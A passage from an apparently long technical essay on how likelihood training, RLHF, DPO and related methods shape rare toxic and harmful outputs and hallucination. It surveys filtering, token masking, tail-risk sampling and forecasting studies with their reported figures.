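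Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct replies from a new set that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data, and this was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. If the model generated new replies before every update, this method would be the same as the simplest form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, which raises the likelihood of correct replies just sampled from the model.

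## Rare toxic text in the training data and what likelihood training does with it

SFT trains a model to give some probability to everything in its dataset, and most large text collections contain some abuse. According to the first half of premise 2, likelihood training therefore leaves some probability on toxic text, however rare it is in the data. The argument applies equally to pretraining, which uses the same objective on far more text and provides much of the evidence.

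### What it costs to ignore rare text

Suppose a fraction $s$ of the training examples is toxic. A model gives toxic text a total probability of $q$ and matches the data in every other respect. The forward KL divergence is then

$$s \log \frac{s}{q} + (1-s) \log \frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

If 0.1% of the examples are toxic and the model gives them a total probability $q$ of one in a million, the forward KL is about 0.006 nats per example. The table shows the forward KL for other values of $q$, with the reverse KL for comparison.

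| Model's probability of toxic text | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0128 | 0.0010 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |

Under forward KL, each further thousandfold cut in the probability of toxic text adds about 0.007 nats, so the penalty grows without limit. Under reverse KL, it levels off at 0.001 nats. The direction of the divergence therefore matters in the way premise 2 supposes, but the amounts are tiny. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a loss of about 2.4 nats per token, or 1,200 nats for a 500-token document. A network short of capacity could easily gain more than 0.006 nats by modelling other text better.

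If $q = \sigma(z)$, the slope of the likelihood loss with respect to $z$ is $q - s$. When $q$ is close to zero, the slope is about −0.001 however small $q$ gets, so training a flexible model raises $z$ until toxic text has the same 0.1% share in the model's distribution as in the data. Above that share, the slope is positive and training lowers $z$.

### Taught and leftover toxicity

Toxicity in a fine-tuned model can come from the fine-tuning data or from pretraining. If the fine-tuning data contains toxic text, the objective trains the model to produce it. If the model learned toxicity in pretraining, fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough to remove it.

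On clean data $s$ is zero and the slope is $q$, so the downward push weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce toxic text. Giving toxic text a probability of one in a thousand adds only 0.001 nats to the loss per example. If 1,000 steps of plain gradient descent halve that probability, the next halving takes 2,000 steps, and reaching one in a million takes about a million steps in total. This calculation treats $z$ as a free parameter. In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the replies to others, which can speed up the removal or undo it.

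Leftover toxicity is weak evidence for premise 2 because the fine-tuning set is already clean, so the model has no toxic text there to cover. For the same reason, cleaning the set would not help much.

### How to measure a rare behaviour

Researchers often study toxic language because software can score it easily. They usually use Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. They conventionally count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more.

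Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had models continue each one 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. They took the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations and averaged these maxima over the prompts. This is the expected maximum toxicity:

$$\mathrm{EMT} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le 25} T(y_i)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score of a continuation. They also reported the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

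Rare toxic continuations can raise a model's expected maximum toxicity score much more than its mean. If 99% of continuations score 0.05 and 1% score 0.9, the high-scoring ones raise the mean only from 0.05 to 0.06. But a batch of 25 has a 22% chance of containing at least one of them, so the expected maximum is 0.24.

The measure can also miss very rare replies. A reply with a probability of one in a million would turn up in only 25 of every million batches. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, in this case those that together make up 90% of the probability. This removes some of the tail that likelihood training supposedly preserves.

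### Filtering the pretraining text

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on about 8 million web pages that users had linked to on Reddit. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of these documents were toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked pages from a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the collection, 2.1% of documents were toxic.

When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, 33% of batches of 25 texts contained at least one toxic text, which implies that about 1.6% of individual texts were toxic. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on C4, a cleaner web collection in which 0.6% of documents are toxic. For that model, 16% of batches contained a toxic text, which implies a rate of about 0.7% of texts. The C4 model generated toxic text at about the rate found in its training data, while GPT-2 did so at less than half the rate found in its own. The comparison is loose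 because it sets 20-token texts against whole documents, and the models differ in other ways.

For a more controlled test, Welbl and colleagues trained the same model on versions of C4 from which they had removed every document that scored above a threshold.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
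|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The objective was the same in all four runs, so the fall in toxicity comes from the data. The strictest filter still left a good deal of measured toxicity, though some of that is classifier error. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations from heavily detoxified models to be harmless, and 30% of the texts from the strictest-filter model that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

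Filtering this heavily raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third of its size and lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 50.1% to 34.9%. The loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, and more on text about female actors than on text about male actors.

A lighter filter did less damage. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote sentences typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as a white-supremacist slogan. They then used a language model to compute how likely each sentence was as a continuation of each document, and discarded documents that made a sentence too likely. This removed 3.7% of the data. Models trained on the rest produced text with lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered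 data, but did slightly worse on standard benchmarks. In a sample that people labelled, most of the documents marked for removal were harmless. Only 9.4% of them were harmful, as were 0.7% of those marked for keeping.

More recent filters have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample that deliberately overrepresented cases where automated systems disagreed. A word list used to build C4 flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. All four filters let through 2,948 sentences that one safety classifier labeled "representation and toxicity". Developers who rely on filtering therefore still train their models on some toxic text, and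 likelihood training makes the models more likely to produce it.

### Toxicity that clean data leaves behind

Gehman and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the two sources of toxicity. They trained GPT-2 further on web documents, using non-toxic documents in one run and toxic ones in the other. The toxicity probabilities were:

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
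|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After more training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

In the toxic run, likelihood training taught GPT-2 toxicity quickly and thoroughly. In the other run, training on clean text removed much of the toxicity GPT-2 had learned, but the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient and so harder to unlearn.

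Fine-tuning on clean data can bring toxicity back. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) fine-tuned small open models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They used Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Before any instruction tuning, Google's Gemma-2-2B gave toxic replies to 6.6% of 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke such replies. Google's tuning cut this to 0.6%, and fine-tuning on Dolly raised it to 6.0%.

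Since Dolly teaches little or no toxicity, fine-tuning most likely weakened the restraint that Google had added and exposed toxic behaviour left from pretraining. This fits the earlier point that nothing in an SFT objective preserves behaviour missing from the dataset. But it can't fully explain the results, because the older Gemma-2B's toxicity rate was 5.0% after pretraining, 1.1% after Google's tuning and 8.8% after fine-tuning on Dolly, well above where it started. Hawkins and colleagues also always took the model's most likely next token, so these figures don't measure how often the model's less likely replies are toxic.

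If what a model learns from toxic text is hard to remove later, discouraging such text from the start should help. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models with 124 million parameters. They gave feedback based on automatic scores for unwanted text, either throughout pretraining or only after a period of ordinary likelihood training. For toxicity and for leaks of personal information, even the best late start did clearly worse. The average score for personal information rose from 0.0013 with feedback throughout to 0.0018 when feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it began after 90% of the data. The gap was wider when they used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out personal information. The late-start model leaked as much after one round of this search as the model with feedback throughout did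 after ten.

### Changing the data or changing the loss

The same paper compares ordinary likelihood training with five alternatives, all on 3.3 billion tokens. The first is filtering. The second, unlikelihood training, adds a term that lowers the probability of each token in low-scoring text. Two others weight the text by its reward. The fifth, conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence according to its score, then trains on all the text by ordinary likelihood. To generate text, the user prompts the model with the "good" marker.

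Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and kept its advantage in the worst part of the distribution. It also gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. This complicates premise 2, because conditional training keeps all the toxic text and a mass-covering objective. The model does cover the toxic text, but mostly under the "bad" marker. The output users see depends on the target distribution after the "good" marker, where toxic text is rare. The two reward-weighted methods, which are more like training on scores, lowered toxicity only slightly.

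In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the training objective and rewrote the data. A language model paraphrased hateful text to remove the abuse and keep the meaning. The software compared the rewriting model's token probabilities with those of a small model trained on the hateful originals, and suppressed the tokens that the small model favoured most. Ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten text lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.54 to 0.20.

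In an ablation, fine-tuning on texts rewritten with a plain instruction lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48. Adding token suppression to the rewriting lowered it to 0.26. The objective and source texts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the rewrites. The full method also cut the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.43 to 0.22, so likelihood training on a narrow dataset made the model's output narrower without any mode-seeking objective. The toxicity figures may overstate the method's effect, because the classifier that helped select the rewrites also scored the finished models. Korbak and colleagues also used one classifier for both jobs.

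Another approach is to keep toxic text in the training data without rewarding the model for predicting it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SLUNG, which labels each token as high-risk or low-risk and applies the usual likelihood loss only to the low-risk ones. High-risk tokens get either no loss (masking) or an unlikelihood loss. They stay in the context, so the model has to make sense of them to predict the low-risk tokens that follow.

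For the main test, Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model, near the end of its pretraining. They mixed 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter into the last 4 billion training tokens. Ordinary likelihood training made the model much more toxic, which both versions of SLUNG largely avoided. After SLUNG training, a simple classifier using the model's internal state could also distinguish toxic from harmless comments better than after ordinary training. The advantage remained after instruction tuning. As in the Dolly experiment, the researchers scored only the most likely continuation, so the result doesn't show what happened to rare ones.

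A second SLUNG experiment has cleaner numbers. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary likelihood | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The last three rows used the same examples, so the change in loss caused the drop in names. Masking did nearly as well as unlikelihood even though it never penalises a name, so most of the effect came from no longer rewarding the names. The masked model learned to write "she" or "he" instead, or to leave out the subject. Because the loss on the remaining tokens was still ordinary likelihood, masking changes what the model has to cover but not the direction of the divergence.

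Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the same masking to keep models from learning medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also tried replacing medical tokens with a blank marker. With replacement, their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, did so poorly on medical text that training on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since unfiltered training then needed about a thirtieth of the computing power. These results seem to conflict with SLUNG, whose masked models understood toxic text better, but the two papers measured different abilities, and a model can learn to recognise a kind of text from its context without learning to produce it.

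Adding a penalty while still rewarding toxic text helped much less. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments, and the share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38%. When they added a penalty based on a probe, a small classifier that detects toxicity from the model's internal activations, the share still rose to 35%. With 100 test prompts and a single run, the 3-point difference could easily be chance. DPO lowered the share from 23% to between 11% and 15%, but it used different training text. It trained the model to favour the least toxic of its own five replies to each prompt over the most toxic.

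*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and DPO on the same OLMo-1B models, pretrained on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
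| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data made the untuned model more toxic, but after SFT the model was slightly less toxic than it would otherwise have been, and after DPO much less. Li and colleagues think the 4chan text gave the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training could suppress with less damage to other abilities. Their evidence comes from one small model, and the benefit shrank when 4chan text made up 20% of the data, but it does show that the amount of toxic text in pretraining doesn't determine how toxic the finished model is.

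DPO's larger effect is consistent with premise 1, but it could also come from the datasets, which again differed between SFT and DPO, or from DPO's term for lowering the probability of rejected replies, which ordinary SFT lacks. Unlikelihood training has such a term too, but does not minimise a reverse KL. In tests by Korbak and colleagues, it resisted attempts to provoke toxic text better than any other method, but was the least robust against leaks of personal information.

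## Rare harmful replies that remain after safety training

If premise 2 is correct and covering preserves rare harmful replies, then training towards a reward should remove them. In theory, it can make them as rare as a developer likes, provided the reward model scores them as harmful. But safety-trained models still give harmful replies to many requests if someone repeats the request often enough. No published experiment appears to show which training objective is responsible for the replies that remain.

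### What the best possible model keeps

RLHF and DPO both aim at $\pi_\star$, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. That factor is never zero, so $\pi_\star$ gives some probability to every reply that the reference model can produce. Suppose the reference model answers a certain request harmfully 1% of the time, and the reward model scores harmful replies lower than all others by Δ. The probability of a harmful reply under $\pi_\star$ is then

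$$\frac{0.01\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

The table gives the result for a reward gap of 1.

| β | Probability of a harmful reply | Harmful replies expected in a billion such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 0.2 | 0.0068% | 68,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000046% | 460 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000000021% | 0.02 |

Only the ratio of the reward gap Δ to β matters, so halving Δ raises the probability of a harmful reply as much as doubling β does. To bring that probability down to one in a billion, Δ has to be about 16 times β.

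A model that can match its target ends up with these probabilities under either direction of KL. If training stops slightly short of the target, reverse KL is still close to zero. At β = 0.1, a model that gives the harmful reply once in 100,000 requests, about 22 times the target rate, has a reverse KL of 0.00002 nats.

Whether 460 in a billion is a lot depends on how many people ask. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a one-in-a-million behaviour could occur thousands of times daily. This estimate assumes that every message could trigger the behaviour, but most messages are nothing like a harmful request.

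The calculation also assumes that the reward model detects the harm. If it scores a harmful reply as highly as a good one, the reply stays at 1% whatever β is. Even if the reward model misses only a small share of harmful replies, those soon make up most of the harmful replies that remain as β falls. Suppose it misses one in a hundred of the harmful replies that the reference model produces. The missed replies keep a combined probability of about one in 10,000 at every β. At β = 0.1, that is about 220 times the combined probability of all the harmful replies it caught.

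A reward model can also score the harmful reply higher than a refusal, perhaps because it reads as more helpful. With a score difference of 0.2, the harmful reply's probability rises from 1% to about 7% at β = 0.1 and to 36% at β = 0.05, so stronger mode-seeking makes the harmful reply more likely in this case.

At the common setting of β = 0.001, a harmful reply with a reward gap of 1 would have almost no probability in the target distribution. If a model trained with such a weak penalty still gives harmful replies, then either the reward fails to penalize some of them or training did not reach the target.

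### How often training meets a rare reply

Training will probably stop before it eliminates harmful replies. With a reward gap of 1, the RLHF objective lowers the probability of a harmful reply no faster than SFT on clean data does, so progress slows under both as the reply becomes rarer.

That push is also an average over all possible replies, but training uses only the replies that the model samples. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used GRPO to make a small reasoning model safer. They sampled eight replies to each of eight prompts at each of 300 steps, or 19,200 replies in all. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about twice in such a run.

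GRPO also makes rare harmful replies hard to remove because it compares rewards only within a group. If the reward only distinguishes safe from unsafe, a group of eight safe replies has equal rewards and provides no training signal. When a harmful reply has a probability of one in 1,000, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only safe replies.

DPO can train a model against harmful replies that the model doesn't produce during training, because the dataset already contains rejected replies. But it directly lowers the probability of only those replies. It affects other harmful replies only to the extent that the network processes them similarly.

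### Why a single reply hides the tail

Many safety tests judge one reply per request, often generated by greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most likely token at every step instead of drawing one at random. When the software does draw at random, a setting called temperature divides the network's scores before the softmax. At temperature 1 the software samples from the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. At temperature 0.5, a token that was a thousandth as likely as the top token becomes a millionth as likely. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

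A greedy test checks only one reply per prompt, taking the most likely token at each step. If a model opens its reply with a refusal 51% of the time and with "Sure" 49% of the time, the greedy reply opens with the refusal and the model will probably pass. Greedy tests are particularly poor at checking premise 2, because safety training of any kind tends to make harmful replies less likely to be the greedy one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment as making undesirable replies atypical, "pushing them toward the tails of the distribution".

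In one example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the greedy reply to a prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled replies were harmful. If the true rate is 3 in 16, another batch of 16 would contain at least one harmful reply about 96% of the time.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 replies.

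For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy reply matched the verdict from repeated runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single reply at temperature 1. The greedy figure is high because greedy replies agree with other greedy replies, so it is weak evidence of what users see at ordinary settings. Much of the instability came from requests where the harm is debatable. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable by Larsen's criterion, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Twenty replies are also too few to detect rare harmful ones.

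### Ten thousand replies to each request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for much rarer harmful replies. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, and used them as written, without jailbreaks. They gave each request to five safety-trained models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model trained for the purpose scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

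| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the count rises from one request to 56. The models' ranking can also change: Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more after 1,000 samples. A developer who tested only one reply per request could therefore choose the model that is more often harmful under repeated sampling.

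The right-hand column shows how many requests have a tail, but gives little information about how large each tail is. A harmful reply with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws, and one with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 10% chance. Even if all 10,000 replies are safe, the tail probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

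The column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a source of error. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would count 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful reply even if every reply were safe. But even if all 56 of Olmo's flagged requests were false alarms, the same rate of false alarms would explain only 17.9 points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. The judge may err more often on some models' style of refusal than on others', but it would have to err several times as often on Llama's to account for the gap.

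Some of the replies that count as harmful are fairly mild. When asked how to forge an identity document, Llama-3.1-8B refused in one reply. In another, it warned that doing so was illegal and then began to list general steps. The judge scored that reply 0.75.

Rewording a request greatly changed its tail probability. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B was 2 in 10,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. These are the worst results from 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase would raise the probability less. Still, a developer who measures the tail probability for one wording can't assume it applies to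 other wordings on the same topic.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Ten thousand replies per request is expensive, and it is still too few for the rarest cases. By Liu and colleagues' reckoning, a reliable estimate of a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million plain samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They draw replies from an altered version of the model, $q$, that gives harmful replies more often, and weight each reply by how much less likely it is under the original model $\pi$. With $h(y) = 1$ for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise,

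$$\Pr_{\pi}(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right]$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply with probability one in 10,000 and the altered version gives it with probability 0.2. Out of 500 replies from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Each is weighted by 1/2,000, the original probability divided by the altered one, so the average over all 500 is about one in 10,000, which matches the original model. If the 500 replies had come from the original model instead, most likely none would have been harmful.

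The altered version must be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can, because the estimate omits any kind that never appears in the altered version's samples. Angell and colleagues therefore choose among candidate versions by forward KL from the ideal sampling distribution, which is a mass-covering divergence. Their estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many.

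That check works only for probabilities large enough to measure by plain sampling. Some of their estimates are much smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also point out that the method needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to collect when the behaviour is rare. They tested an alternative on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, each with an independent estimate of its true probability. For the rarest group, where the event was that particular tokens appeared, the alternative was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and detecting a token is much easier than judging whether a reply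 is harmful.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without using the altered version. Their method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups by how likely they seem to end up harmful. It then copies those that seem most likely to be harmful, drops some of the rest, and adjusts the weights of those that remain so that each group's total probability stays the same. Poor sorting makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average.

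### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A deployed model also meets far more requests than any test set contains, and a few of them will have much larger tail probabilities than anything the developer tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to those requests from the riskiest ones in a small test. They call a request's tail probability $p$ its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score

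$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above $\psi$ is close to a straight line once $\psi$ is large. Let $\psi(n)$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

to the ten highest scores in the test set, and extend the line to the number of requests they expect in deployment.

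The line means that $-\log p$ for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a tail probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a tail probability of one in 10,000. Then $-\log p$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds as large. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 6.1 for 10,000 requests, a probability of 0.2%, and then 4.1 for 100,000 requests, a probability of 1.7%, whereas the highest probability in a test of 1,000 requests would have been one in 10,000.

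The main experiment tested requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 requests, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a model seem safer than it is.

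Some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Ten data points are few for fitting a line, and Jones and colleagues warn that the result depends on which requests are in the test set.

Most of these tests counted only one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because its exact probability can be calculated in a single pass through the network. Paraphrases didn't count. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched each reply for a telling keyword. The forecasts remained accurate in this test, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

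Harm can occur even if no single request is especially risky. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, again more accurately than the simpler method. All their forecasts assume that users in deployment send the same kinds of requests as those in the test set, but an attacker who adapts to the model will not.

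### Which stage of training leaves the tail

Neither set of measurements shows which objective is responsible. Developers train chat models in several stages, and Lambert notes that the makers of the leading models have not published full details. Tülu 3, an open recipe Lambert uses as an example, consists of SFT, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Olmo-3-7B also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Its 17.9% could be left over from pretraining, come from the SFT data, or have appeared later. Jones and colleagues included two base models and two Claude models, but their accuracy figures pool all four.

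The natural test would be to sample one model many times per request after each training stage and measure how often it gives rare harmful replies. No published study appears to have done this, although the Olmo 3 checkpoints are public. Existing measurements by stage give average rates. Latif and colleagues judged one greedy reply to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives averages over three runs at temperature 0.7. The table combines both sets of results for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, with the developers' safety scores converted to failure rates.

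| Stage | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Failures, StrongREJECT | Failures, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | – | – | – |
| SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 12.3% | 11.9% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |

SFT produced most of the safety gain on the two tests that include the base model, although it is supposedly the method that lets harmful replies persist. The later stages made the model less safe on three of the four harmful sets and safer on HarmBench. Part of the SFT model's safety may come from refusing more of everything, since it also refused many more of the harmless requests worded like attacks (last column). In Tülu 3, the last stage also reduced safety slightly. The average score on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 for the 8-billion-parameter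 model and from 89.0 to 88.3 for the 70-billion one (*Tulu 3*, 2024).

The pattern does not hold for Olmo's sister model, Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Think went through the same three kinds of training in the same order, but on different data. In the developers' tests, its failure rate on StrongREJECT fell from 25.2% after SFT to 24.5% after DPO and 21.0% at the end of training, while Instruct's rose. If the training objective alone determined how the failure rate changed, both models' rates should have moved in the same direction.

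Latif and colleagues also tested five Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. The one trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe replies to 10.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests, the one trained on mathematics to 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks to 55.7%, above the base model's 39.0%. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't depend on how the model replies to harmful requests, so any change in those replies is a side effect. Differences in data and rewards moved the unsafe rate by 45 points, even though all these models were trained with reinforcement learning.

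Two models with the same average unsafe rate can differ in how many requests ever get a harmful reply. If one model always complies with 3 requests in 100 and never with the rest, and another complies with every request 3% of the time, both have an average unsafe rate of 3%. After 10,000 replies to each request, however, the first will have given a harmful reply to 3% of requests and the second to all of them. Reinforcement learning could therefore make rare harmful replies less common without changing the average, or change the average without making them less common. Temperature has little effect on the average. When Latif and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1 for Olmo's SFT checkpoint, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1%.

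Measuring the rate of rare harmful replies to the StrongREJECT requests at each of Olmo's three Instruct checkpoints would take about 9.4 million replies in total with plain sampling, or under a million with importance sampling at 1,000 replies per request. This would show how the rate changes from one training stage to the next. To attribute the change to the objective, researchers would also have to train copies of one model by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using the same judge to decide which replies are good.

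## Hallucination from imitation and hallucination from rewarded guessing

According to premise 3, training on scores makes a model confidently wrong. Imitation can do the same, because a model that imitates text learns what true statements look like, and a false birthday looks just like a true one. Training on scores encourages guessing whenever a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", because a guess is sometimes right. The two causes call for different remedies, and only rewarded guessing fits premise 3.

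### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that likelihood training produces false statements even in a favourable setting, where every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them to the rest of the data. One example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If the training text doesn't contain such a fact, the model has no way to tell the true version from the many false ones.

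The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of the next batch of data that will be new is roughly the number of items that have appeared exactly once so far, divided by the total. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source will give birthdays that the corpus lacks.

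In this setting, a calibrated model produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. It therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. For each of these birthdays, 364 dates are wrong and one is right, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Under this bound, the hallucination rate is at least the share of training facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. One correction is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, and the other shrinks as the training set grows. The bound assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

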